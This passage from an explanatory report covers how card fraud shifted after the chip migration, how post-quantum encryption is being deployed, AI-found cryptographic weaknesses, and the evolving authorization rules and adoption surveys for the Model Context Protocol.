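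The US evidence for displacement is stronger. From 2015 to 2016, in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total card fraud increased slightly. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, found that remote fraud also rose as a share of remote spending, so higher sales alone do not explain the increase in remote fraud.

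The chip may still have helped reduce fraud. UK card fraud fell from 0.14% of card spending in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008, according to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*, and UK Finance puts it at 0.057% in 2025. Part of the later fall came from separate protections for online payments, such as one-time passcodes. Criminals now trick customers into revealing those codes, but the average loss per case of remote fraud has dropped by more than half in a decade, to £132.

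### Why the networks could shift the loss

A few card networks could change the rules for a whole country because every participating bank and shop has agreed by contract to follow them, directly or through a payment processor. In the United States they did so without a government mandate. They also chose the same date, so a shop could not avoid the change by favouring another card network. Nobody has comparable contracts with all the operators of computer networks that still run IPv4.

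The networks could also usually tell who was at fault. A payment record shows whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal read it, so a bank can assign the loss without a long investigation. When a chip terminal falls back to the stripe, the shop has to send a code marking the payment as a fallback, and the networks can take action against shops with too many fallbacks, according to the trade publication The Green Sheet.

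But these records are only as reliable as the people and machines that produce them. Anderson and Murdoch describe a man whose card was stolen in Turkey. His bank refused a refund because the shop had reported a PIN payment, but he obtained the receipt and found that the thief had signed for the goods.

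## Post-quantum encryption: one transition at two speeds

Organisations are adopting post-quantum cryptography before anyone is known to have broken the encryption it replaces, whereas card networks replaced the magnetic stripe after criminals had been copying it for years. The main threat to current encryption is the quantum computer, which uses quantum effects to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that web encryption relies on. Today's quantum computers are much too small and error-prone to do this. In a 2024 survey, well over half of the experts thought the chance of a quantum computer breaking a standard RSA key within 15 years was at least about even.

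Encryption has to change before anyone has a large quantum computer, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years and finishes upgrading its connections in 2030. Whatever it sent just before the upgrade is safe only if nobody has a large quantum computer before 2040. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes that adversaries are already collecting traffic for this purpose, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

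### Agreeing on a key and proving an identity

Public-key cryptography serves two purposes when a browser opens an HTTPS connection. Key agreement lets the browser and server agree on a secret key even though outsiders can see every message between them. Signatures prove that the server is the one named in the certificate. The browser and server then use the secret key to encrypt the page with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which quantum computers do not seriously threaten.

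Attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later, which makes replacing key agreement urgent. Recorded traffic doesn't make replacing signatures urgent, because somebody who learns to forge them in 2035 can't go back and impersonate a bank in 2026. New key agreement also protects a connection against later decryption as soon as both ends use it. New signatures protect a site only once browsers stop accepting the old kind for it, because until then an attacker can forge an old one. Ozment and Schechter described the same difficulty with unsigned messages.

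### How key agreement spread

NIST opened a competition for quantum-resistant algorithms in 2016 and received 82 submissions. In August 2024 it published three standards: ML-KEM for key agreement, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes how engineers had already begun to use an early version of ML-KEM together with X25519, the elliptic-curve method in most web connections. In this hybrid arrangement the browser and server run both methods, obtain two secrets and mix them:

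session key = KDF(s_old, s_new)

Here s_old and s_new are the secrets from the old and new methods, and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns them into one key. An attacker needs both secrets to recover the session key.

Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key agreement for nearly all its customers' websites in October 2022, and Google did so for most of its own servers in 2023. Google then made it the default in desktop Chrome in March 2024. Firefox on desktop and Chrome on Android followed that November, and Apple's new operating systems did in autumn 2025. Most users and site owners took no action, and many probably never knew about the change.

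Cloudflare's measurements below show the result. The first figure comes from Cloudflare's *The state of the post-quantum Internet* (2024), the next two from InfoQ (2025) and Cloudflare (2025), the April figure from Cloudflare (2026), and the June figure from Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026). TechnologyChecker took the last two from Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics site.

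| Date | What Cloudflare counted | Share using post-quantum key agreement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | TLS 1.3 connections | nearly 2% |
| Start of 2025 | Human web traffic | 29% |
| Late 2025 | Human web traffic | 52% |
| April 2026 | Human web traffic | over 65% |
| June 2026 | Browser traffic | over two-thirds |
| July–September 2025 | All requests, bots included | 32.04% |
| July–September 2026 | All requests, bots included | 57.30% |

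The rise in the post-quantum share of all requests implies a logistic growth rate r of about 1.0 per year, or a little over four years to go from 10% to 90%. That is slightly faster than HTTPS in Chrome. Bots made 35.49% of requests in the latest quarter. If at least two-thirds of the other requests used post-quantum encryption, at most about 40% of bot requests did. Bots often rely on software libraries that their developers have to update, while browsers mostly update automatically.

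These figures come from a network that supports the new method on every site it serves, so they mainly reflect which browsers people use. Adoption by servers is lower. A scan of the top 100,000 domains found support on 39% in September 2025, up from 28% six months earlier. In October 2025, Cloudflare found support on only 3.7% of its customers' origin servers, the machines that hold the original pages. A visitor's request could therefore travel to Cloudflare with post-quantum encryption and continue to the origin without it.

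### Equipment that rejected longer messages

Google first tried post-quantum key agreement in Chrome in 2016, and ran a larger experiment with Cloudflare in 2018. In the second experiment, connections broke for a small but significant fraction of users. The first message a browser sends had almost always fitted into one network packet, and the makers of some load balancers and other network equipment had assumed it always would, although the TLS standard allows longer messages. The new keys made the message too long for one packet. Even the smallest version of ML-KEM adds 1,568 bytes to the exchange, compared with 64 for X25519.

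Chrome's developers contacted the manufacturers one by one. Without these faults, Cloudflare thinks, Chrome would probably have introduced post-quantum key agreement five years earlier.

Cloudflare met the same problem with its customers' origin servers. Sending the larger key immediately would have broken 0.05% of connections, or one in 2,000. Asking first whether the server could handle it worked everywhere but added a round trip, and Cloudflare made this slower method the default for most customers. Even a small failure rate matters at Cloudflare's scale, because it handles about 18 million new TLS connections a second from visitors alone.

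### Why signatures take longer

An ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, according to Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*, and a single connection needs several. A first visit to Cloudflare's blog involves five signatures and two public keys. They cover the chain of certificates, the connection and two receipts that prove the certificate authority logged the certificate publicly. Switching them all to ML-DSA would add about 15 kilobytes.

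How much that matters depends on how much data the connection carries. Researchers at Amazon argue that a typical connection carries hundreds of kilobytes, so the delay would barely be noticeable. In Cloudflare's data, however, half of new QUIC connections carry 8.1 kilobytes or less from server to browser, and larger signatures would more than double that amount. In a 2021 experiment, Cloudflare found that an extra 9 kilobytes slowed the opening of a connection by about 15%. Google's limit for such a slowdown in Chrome is 10%. Some browsers and network equipment also failed when the certificate chain exceeded 10 kilobytes, much as they had with long first messages.

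The number of organisations that must act is a bigger obstacle. Certificate authorities keep their keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that must support the new algorithms and then be audited. The CA/Browser Forum must approve the algorithms, and browser makers must decide to trust the new certificates. Standards writers also spent almost a year on two details of ML-DSA certificates. Nearly all the writers agreed that a private key should be stored as a 32-byte seed, but some vendors had already created keys without keeping the seeds, so the final text allows three formats. In October 2025 no public website used a post-quantum certificate, and by June 2026 only Cloudflare's early pilots did. Cloudflare does not expect broad support before 2027.

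Google and Cloudflare are testing a design that avoids most of the extra data. With Merkle tree certificates, an authority signs a whole batch of certificates at once, and each site sends a proof of less than 800 bytes that its certificate belongs to the batch. The only signature still sent is the one on the connection itself. Cloudflare plans to offer these certificates to visitors in mid-2027.

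Sites will still need old certificates for old browsers. Cloudflare suggests a rule like HSTS that would let a site tell newer browsers to accept only post-quantum certificates from it. Organisations must also replace any passwords and access tokens that their old connections may have exposed. Cloudflare expects all this to take years.

### The official timetables

NIST's draft transition plan, IR 8547, deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography by 2030 and disallows them by 2035. The NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules, issued in 2022, set earlier dates for military and intelligence systems. Other governments have chosen similar years.

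Two research results in 2026 suggested that a quantum computer able to break current encryption might arrive sooner than expected. In 2025 Craig Gidney had already cut the estimated number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key from 20 million to under one million. In March 2026 Google announced a much faster algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, but published only a proof that it had the algorithm. The company Oratomic estimated that 10,000 qubits of a different type could be enough. Nobody has built such a machine at that scale. Still, Google and Cloudflare have both set 2029 as their deadline for full migration, as *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026) reports, and both now give priority to signatures.

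In June, President Trump set new federal deadlines for moving to post-quantum encryption (White House, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). Two days later, the budget office's director added a schedule for other systems (Vought, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

| Who must act | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security agencies | Buy only quantum-resistant products | from 1 January 2027 |
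| US national security agencies | Migrate existing systems | 2030–2033 |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | New key agreement | end of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | New signatures | end of 2031 |
| US civilian agencies, remaining systems | Complete migration | 2035 |
| Australia | Complete migration | 2030 |
| European Union | Migrate, depending on the use | 2030 or 2035 |
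| United Kingdom, large organisations | Have a plan, then complete migration | 2028, then 2035 |

Trump moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 only for key agreement in the most important systems, a limit that some news reports left out.

Cloudflare objected that the order doesn't define "transition", which could mean supporting, preferring or enforcing the new algorithms. Only enforcement stops attackers from exploiting the old ones. Vought told agencies to make sure that devices can be configured to use only acceptable algorithms, but someone still has to configure them that way.

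Federal deadlines also have a poor record. Agencies widely missed theirs for IPv6, and purchasing rules probably achieved more. Trump's order gives regulators 180 days to propose a purchasing rule that would require federal contractors to comply with NIST's cryptographic standards by the end of 2030. Cloudflare, itself a contractor, thinks this may have more effect than anything else in the order. Suppliers could meet the rule easily for some products. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists cloud platforms, browsers and messaging software as categories where post-quantum versions are widely available. Routers, firewalls, email servers and hardware security modules are still in transition.

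### What AI has changed

Until 2026 the timetable depended mainly on progress in quantum computing. AI models have since started to find weaknesses in the mathematics of both old and new algorithms.

One early case was HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme from a team that included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam (Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026)). It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in NIST's search for additional signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in the grid that previous attackers had not exploited. For the smallest key size,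 this cut the work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but they would have had to double in size to regain their intended strength, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

As that title indicates, Claude also helped set a factoring record. Recovering an RSA private key means factoring a very large number. RSA-896 is a challenge number of 896 bits, while websites that use RSA have keys of at least 2,048 bits. Those keys are far harder to factor, so the record did not endanger those websites.

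On 30 November Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a new theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said the attack was nowhere near practical but made it somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, one of the outside experts who assessed the result, said that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves (Free Press Journal, *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*).

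Two days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration, partly in response to other discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to migrate their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

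*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA had asked them to pause the research, partly for fear that China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* (HeadTopics) describes a narrower request, that the companies leave the work to small teams that coordinate with the agency. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

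Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate danger. If it leads to a working attack, the attacker may not need a quantum computer, and the argument that signatures can wait until one exists would fail.

### Hurrying to a scheme that later breaks

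New algorithms can fail suddenly. Google and Cloudflare tested two in 2018, one of which included SIKE. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE completely in about an hour on a laptop. If Chrome had introduced post-quantum encryption five years earlier, as Cloudflare thinks it could have, it might have chosen SIKE. By February 2024, researchers had also completely broken ten of the 40 signature schemes that NIST published for review in July 2023. ML-KEM and ML-DSA have survived much longer scrutiny, but both rely on lattices, so one discovery could weaken both. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten lattice-based cryptography, and experts took ten days to find the error in it.

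For key agreement, the hybrid method makes moving early fairly safe. If Chrome had deployed SIKE alongside X25519, users would have kept their existing protection when SIKE was broken. X25519 also protects against programming mistakes in the new method. The overhead is small, since X25519 adds only 64 bytes, and post-quantum key agreement as a whole makes Chrome connections about 4% slower to open.

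Hybrid signatures are less attractive because the browser must check two signatures instead of one, and a 2025 draft standard listed 18 possible combinations. Vought permits hybrids but describes them as an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". The cautious alternative is SLH-DSA, which doesn't depend on lattices but has even larger signatures and takes longer to sign. That makes it a poor choice for web pages, but it may suit software updates, which devices check only occasionally.

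Waiting has risks too. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego points out that a company that stops migrating stays on methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break than their post-quantum replacements. The recent AI findings strengthen his argument, because the reported weaknesses in current encryption worried governments enough to act, while the attack on lattices remains theoretical.

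The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at breaking ciphers at almost the best possible time, because the world is still choosing replacements. The HAWK attack supports this view, because nobody had deployed HAWK. But Green also warns, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), that some AI findings are hard to verify. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running its code, whereas Anthropic's model took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, and two of the company's researchers then took nearly a month to be confident that it was right. If reviewers cannot keep up, standards bodies may have to decide without knowing whether a reported weakness is real.

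### Crypto agility

Any algorithm might fail, so engineers want to be able to replace one without rebuilding everything around it. They call this ability crypto agility. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers it a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

In practice, according to Vought, this requires programmers to use libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins, and to put the choice of algorithm in a configuration file so that administrators can change it without new software. Protocols should also let the two sides negotiate a method they both support, and systems that store keys must handle new types and sizes. TLS already works largely this way, which helped Google and Cloudflare replace an early version of ML-KEM with the final one in 2024.

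Offering many algorithms doesn't guarantee that a system can replace them easily, and each extra option adds code to test and another possible weak point. TLS developers settled on one hybrid method for key agreement, and it spread quickly. IPsec vendors lacked a common standard and shipped incompatible versions, which Cloudflare says delayed the IPsec migration by years.

An organisation must also know where it uses cryptography. In 2023 Cloudflare asked every engineering team to stop work and check its connections, and many found that ordinary software updates had already upgraded those connections. Cloudflare therefore advises starting with the most exposed systems instead of first compiling a complete inventory. The US Defense Department's trouble with its IPv6 deadlines suggests that large organisations still need at least a rough inventory.

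Agility is hardest to add to equipment already in use. Many devices check the signature on their basic software with a key built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that this check may be impossible to update after purchase. It advises buyers to require quantum-resistant signatures from the start, along with enough memory and processing power for later algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Owners of older devices without that capacity will have to replace them.

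## MCP: adding authorization to a protocol already in use

When Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, it did not require servers to authenticate callers or to decide what each caller could do (authorization). Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after the release, and note that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. MCP's maintainers have been adding authorization rules since March 2025. Adopting these rules requires updating software, which is easier than replacing the devices that hold back post-quantum encryption, but thousands of separate developers have to make the updates.

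### Local and remote servers

An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email. An MCP client is the part of an AI application, such as Claude or ChatGPT, that connects to servers. When a user asks an assistant to find last month's invoices, for example, the client gives the AI model a list of available tools, and the model picks one and fills in the search terms. The client then sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model.

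A local server runs on the user's own computer and exchanges messages directly with the application that starts it, so outsiders cannot normally reach it over the internet. A remote server runs elsewhere and receives calls over HTTP, as a website does. Anyone who finds its address can call it unless it requires credentials. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the missing authorization rules to MCP's origins as a way of connecting local tools.

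The omission probably helped MCP spread. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) attributes MCP's growth to how easily developers can open an existing database or cloud service to AI agents. Popular hosting platforms give each new server a public address without requiring authentication, so a developer who does nothing about security ends up with an open server. Anderson and Moore expected companies to neglect security on a new platform until they had won their market. MCP's history fits that pattern, although its local origins offer a more innocent explanation for the omission.

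### Four revisions

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, a common standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on an account at another service without sharing the password. When a client first calls a protected MCP server, the server rejects the call and directs the client to an authorization server, the system that handles logins. The client opens that system's login page in the user's browser. After the user logs in and approves the request, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a string it attaches to every later call.

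Zhou and colleagues trace the rules up to November 2025, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement covers the July 2026 version.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authentication requirements for remote servers |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for remote servers; protection for the one-time code; dynamic client registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | A standard way to find the authorization server; tokens tied to one MCP server |
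| 25 November 2025 | Client metadata documents preferred, with dynamic registration as a fallback |
| 28 July 2026 | Dynamic registration deprecated; clients must check which authorization server has replied |

The March 2025 version of MCP protects the one-time code with a method called PKCE. The client invents a random secret and sends only a scrambled version of it with the login request. The client must then send the original secret to exchange the code for a token, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.

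The June 2025 change dealt with stolen or misused tokens. Without it, a malicious MCP server that received a user's token could try it on other servers that accepted tokens from the same login system. Under the new rules, the client names the intended server when it requests a token, and each server must reject tokens issued for a different one.

The July 2026 check guards against a mix-up attack, in which a client using several authorization servers is tricked into sending one server's authorization code to another. The client compares the name in the authorization server's reply with the name it expected. According to an earlier Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, this attack is a particular problem for MCP because one client typically connects to many servers. The maintainers are introducing the check in stages. Authorization servers should include their name now, and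 a future version will require clients to reject replies without it.

MCP's maintainers have tightened the rules for authorization but still don't require every server to use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorization optional and said remote servers "should" follow the rules, which is weaker than "must" in technical standards. Zuplo's *MCP authentication* reports that the same is true of the July 2026 version. A remote server that lets anybody use its tools can therefore comply fully with the standard.

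### The rise and fall of dynamic registration

Before a program can use OAuth, the authorization server needs a way to identify it. Traditionally, the program's developer registers with each service in advance, providing a name, a logo, and the web addresses to which the service may send users back after login. The service then issues an ID for the program. This works when a developer connects to a few large services, but not when users expect any MCP client to connect to any MCP server, because no developer can register with thousands of server operators.

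Dynamic client registration, a published IETF standard, removes the need for clients to sign up in advance. The client sends its name, logo and return addresses to the authorization server, which immediately issues it an ID. MCP's maintainers recommended this method in March 2025, demoted it to a fallback that November and deprecated it in July 2026, 16 months after recommending it.

The authorization server cannot verify what the client tells it. Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, points out that anyone can register any name and that the server cannot detect an impersonator. A fraudster could register a program under the name of a well-known assistant, give their own website as the return address, and send a victim the login link. The approval page would show the assistant's name. If the victim approved, the server would send the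 code to the fraudster. PKCE would not help, because the fraudster's program started the login and holds the secret.

Dynamic registration is also a burden for honest operators. According to GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*, the software company has to keep an ever-growing database of registrations and decide when each one expires. Zuplo's *MCP identity provider support* lists seven login products, checked in July 2026, and four of them, including Microsoft Entra ID and Amazon Cognito, did not offer dynamic registration. A company that used one of these four could not follow MCP's recommendation without adding other software.

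The replacement is a client metadata document. The client's developer publishes a short file on its website listing the client's name and permitted return addresses, and the file's web address serves as the client's ID. The Model Context Protocol proposal requires that this address use HTTPS and that the file contain an ID matching it exactly. When a client presents its ID, the authorization server fetches the file and checks that the return address is listed there. The server can keep a temporary copy of the file, but it does not need a permanent registration for each client.

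An attacker who presents a well-known assistant's ID now fails, because the attacker's return address is not in the assistant's file. The attacker could still publish a file with a misleading name on another domain, but a careful user or administrator could notice the wrong domain. The method relies on domain names and HTTPS certificates for its security, so an attacker who obtains a false certificate, as in the Softaculous case, might get around it.

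Parecki acknowledges that metadata documents do not solve the problem for desktop applications. These applications usually receive the login reply at an address on the user's own computer, and another program on that computer can present the same ID and wait for the reply at a similar address. A metadata document also identifies only the client program, not which agent is acting or for whom. NIST's work on agent identity covers that question.

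*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) was still an IETF draft under revision on 2 November, more than three months after MCP's maintainers had made its design the standard method. Developers are therefore replacing a finished standard with a draft whose details could still change. That risk seems reasonable, given how easily attackers can abuse the finished standard.

### Old registrations stay open

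The July text from Model Context Protocol (2026) sets out an order of preference for clients that support every method. Such a client uses an ID arranged in advance if it has one, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and as a last resort it asks the user to enter the details. This lets developers switch at different times, but it also keeps dynamic registration, the older method, in use. According to Anthropic, Claude normally uses a metadata document only if the authorization server advertises two separate settings, and otherwise falls back to dynamic registration. An operator who adds support for metadata documents but forgets the second setting may not notice that Claude is still using dynamic registration.

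As long as an authorization server accepts dynamic registration as a fallback, a fraudster can register a false name there, even if every genuine client has switched to metadata documents. Operators get the full benefit of the switch only when they turn dynamic registration off, which cuts off clients that have not switched. Scalekit's *Announcing CIMD support for MCP Client registration* advises leaving the fallback on for those clients. Scalekit sells login software and wants its customers' connections to work, but most operators also have an incentive to keep clients connected.

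Dynamic registration must stay in the standard until at least the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. Under the release schedule the maintainers adopted in November 2026, that version is planned for 28 September 2027, two and a half years after they first recommended the method. Removing it from the standard will not disable it on any server.

### Measuring how many servers are open

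Zhou and colleagues carried out the most carefully described survey of authentication on remote MCP servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two databases of internet-connected systems, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

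Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone see their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key, which is a fixed string that works like a password. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. A static key can be enough for one person's server, but it gives users no standard way to log in and approve access from different applications.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one belonged to a business that had meant to keep it internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

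Using OAuth did not make a server secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Problems with dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account or read private information. The researchers' reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

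The 119 servers do not represent all OAuth servers. Zhou and colleagues started with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because they could not automate their tests on the others. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, and seven that behaved abnormally. They could not test another 573, including 316 with strict company access controls. The selection therefore favoured servers that used the method with the best-known weaknesses and left out some of the best-protected ones. The finding is strong evidence that dynamic registration was usually insecure in practice, but weaker evidence about servers that arrange client IDs in advance.

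Padilla, an independent security researcher, reported in August 2026 a much worse result, that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested had no OAuth. The 414 came from 640 live servers that Padilla confirmed over four rounds in July, after collecting candidates from eleven sources, including code-sharing sites, software directories and certificate records. A third figure comes from *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), a security engineer's blog post that uses data from the AllMCPs directory.

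| Published | Servers | What was counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 7,973 | No authentication | 40.55% | Zhou and colleagues |
| May 2026 | 7,973 | No OAuth | 69.55% | Zhou and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 414 | No OAuth | 91.8% | Padilla |
| December 2026 | 8,774 | No authentication | 53% | Aleinikov |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between having no OAuth and having no authentication. A server that requires a static key has authentication but no OAuth. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 40.55% of servers are open. Adding those that require a static key brings the share without OAuth to 69.55%, which is the right number to compare with Padilla's 91.8%.

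The remaining gap of 22 percentage points probably comes from differences between the samples. Padilla wanted to see how the tools behaved when called, which is easier to test on a server that does not require a login. Code-sharing sites and free directories may also contain more hobby projects than the databases Zhou and colleagues used. Because the two studies used different lists of servers, the rise from 40.55% in May to 53% in December does not show that security got worse.

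MCP servers also come and go quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in the third round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Some may have been temporarily offline, but many were probably short experiments. The share of open servers can then stay high even if every long-running server improves, because people keep putting new experiments online.

None of these surveys weights servers by usage. As with HTTPS, the busiest servers may be well ahead of the rest. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Claude's directory lists just over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day. Those servers equal only a little over 1% of the 70,000 potential servers, so even if all of them had excellent security, it would hardly affect the results of a survey of the whole internet.

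### Which version do servers speak?

*MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the security company Censys, reports an internet scan that found 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026. Of these, 89.4% showed the March 2025 version of the protocol, 8.3% the original version, and only 1.7% the June or November 2025 versions. Taken at face value, this would mean that almost nobody had adopted the two latest revisions, which were then ten and five months old.

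The 89.4% may include servers that also supported newer versions. At that time, a client began a connection by proposing a version, and a server that supported it was supposed to reply with the same one. Censys described March 2025 as the current version, although two newer ones existed. If its scanner proposed that version, a fully updated server that still supported it would have replied "March 2025" and looked out of date. The 89.4% would then count all servers that could use the March 2025 version, whether or not they also supported newer ones. The 8.3% would be more worrying, because those servers apparently could not use any version with authorization rules.

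Censys' count rose to more than 21,000 within about a week, but this doesn't measure MCP's growth that week, because the scanners had started looking only on 24 April and were still finding servers that already existed. Some of the servers were also fake. Censys believes one that offered production passwords and keys was probably a trap for attackers. Another server, apparently on somebody's laptop, advertised full control of the machine's command line and clipboard.

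The most direct evidence on adoption of the July 2026 rules comes from a small project called letsauth. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* tracks 39 public servers, including those of Airtable, Atlassian and Zoom, against 23 requirements. By 3 November the project had observations for 611 of the 897 combinations, leaving almost a third unknown, even for well-known companies. Its scanner reads only the settings that servers publish, so it can detect whether a login system advertises support for metadata documents but not whether a server rejects a token meant for another server. These data are useful for checking a particular server but too incomplete to give a reliable rate of adoption.

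### The software kits were ready, but the servers were not

Most developers build MCP servers and clients with an SDK, a software kit that handles the protocol's details. The four main SDKs, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the July 2026 version on its release day. Their developers had ten weeks to prepare because the maintainers froze the text on 21 May. Few of the earlier transitions had tools ready so early.

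After a kit is updated, the developer of each server built with it still has to install the new version, fix any code that no longer works, test the result and put it online. The July revision made this harder than usual by removing sessions. Previously, a client opened a session with a server, and every later request had to reach a machine that knew about that session. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it. This makes large services easier to run, but a server that used sessions to remember a shopping basket or an open web page needs another way to keep track of it.

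The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, expected most servers that only look up information to need modest changes. It advised operators of servers with sessions, long-running tasks or remote access to plan a broader review. Remote servers most need the new authorization rules, but they also tend to require the most work to update.

MCP's maintainers report that developers spend more of their integration time on authorization than on anything else. Zuplo, which sells software for managing such connections, estimates that a developer can add an API key in an afternoon but needs days to set up OAuth, mostly because of the authorization server. Operators also depend on the companies that make their login systems. None of the seven products Zuplo checked fully supported the standard field for tying a token to one MCP server, more than a year after MCP's rules introduced it. Some offered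 alternatives, which developers had to learn separately.

Server developers also gain little by updating before clients do. By 20 November, only two of the 22 clients in Zuplo's *MCP compatibility matrix* were known to use the July version, both of them developer tools. For eight others the published version was older, and for twelve no version was published, so the real number may be higher. Anthropic itself was still rolling out support across its Claude products on release day, although GitHub's server had been ready five days before. Zuplo advises server developers to support the new version and keep accepting the old opening message. In the critical-mass model, a developer who follows this advice has to maintain both versions and gains little from the new one until the large AI applications use it.

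Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. A developer who followed the March 2025 recommendations would have built dynamic registration, which has since been deprecated. Frequent revisions let the maintainers correct mistakes early, but they can also lead developers to wait for the next version.

Download counts don't show how far servers have got in adding authorization. In July 2026, the maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits, and Anthropic gave a figure of over 400 million on the same day. Automated systems often download a kit again each time they rebuild a program, and a download can be of an old version.

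### A disagreement about local servers

MCP's OAuth rules do not apply to local servers, which need a different kind of protection. An AI application starts a local server by running a command on the user's computer, and the server then has the same access to files as the user. An outsider who can change that command can run any program on the computer.

In April 2026, critics and MCP's maintainers disagreed about who should prevent this. The proposed fix would have broken existing servers. The maintainers held application developers responsible, since they decide what commands their applications run.

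The maintainers' answer is defensible, since an application's developer knows where its commands come from and MCP's maintainers do not. But it depends on every developer taking care, and the users of a careless developer's application bear the loss, whereas a change to MCP could have protected everyone at once. Three months later, the maintainers were willing to break existing servers to make MCP easier to run at scale. The two changes are not quite equivalent, because operators can stay on the old version of MCP for a while and still serve clients that accept it. Still, less than 18 months after launch, the installed base was already limiting what the maintainers would do for security.

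### Notice periods, tests and company sign-on

The maintainers have tried to make later changes less disruptive. Since July 2026, they must wait at least 12 months after deprecating a feature before removing it, and removal needs a separate proposal. This gives server developers time to plan, but it also keeps a feature with a known weakness, such as dynamic registration, in the standard for normally at least another year. The 12-month minimum is still far shorter than the time the IETF took to retire TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

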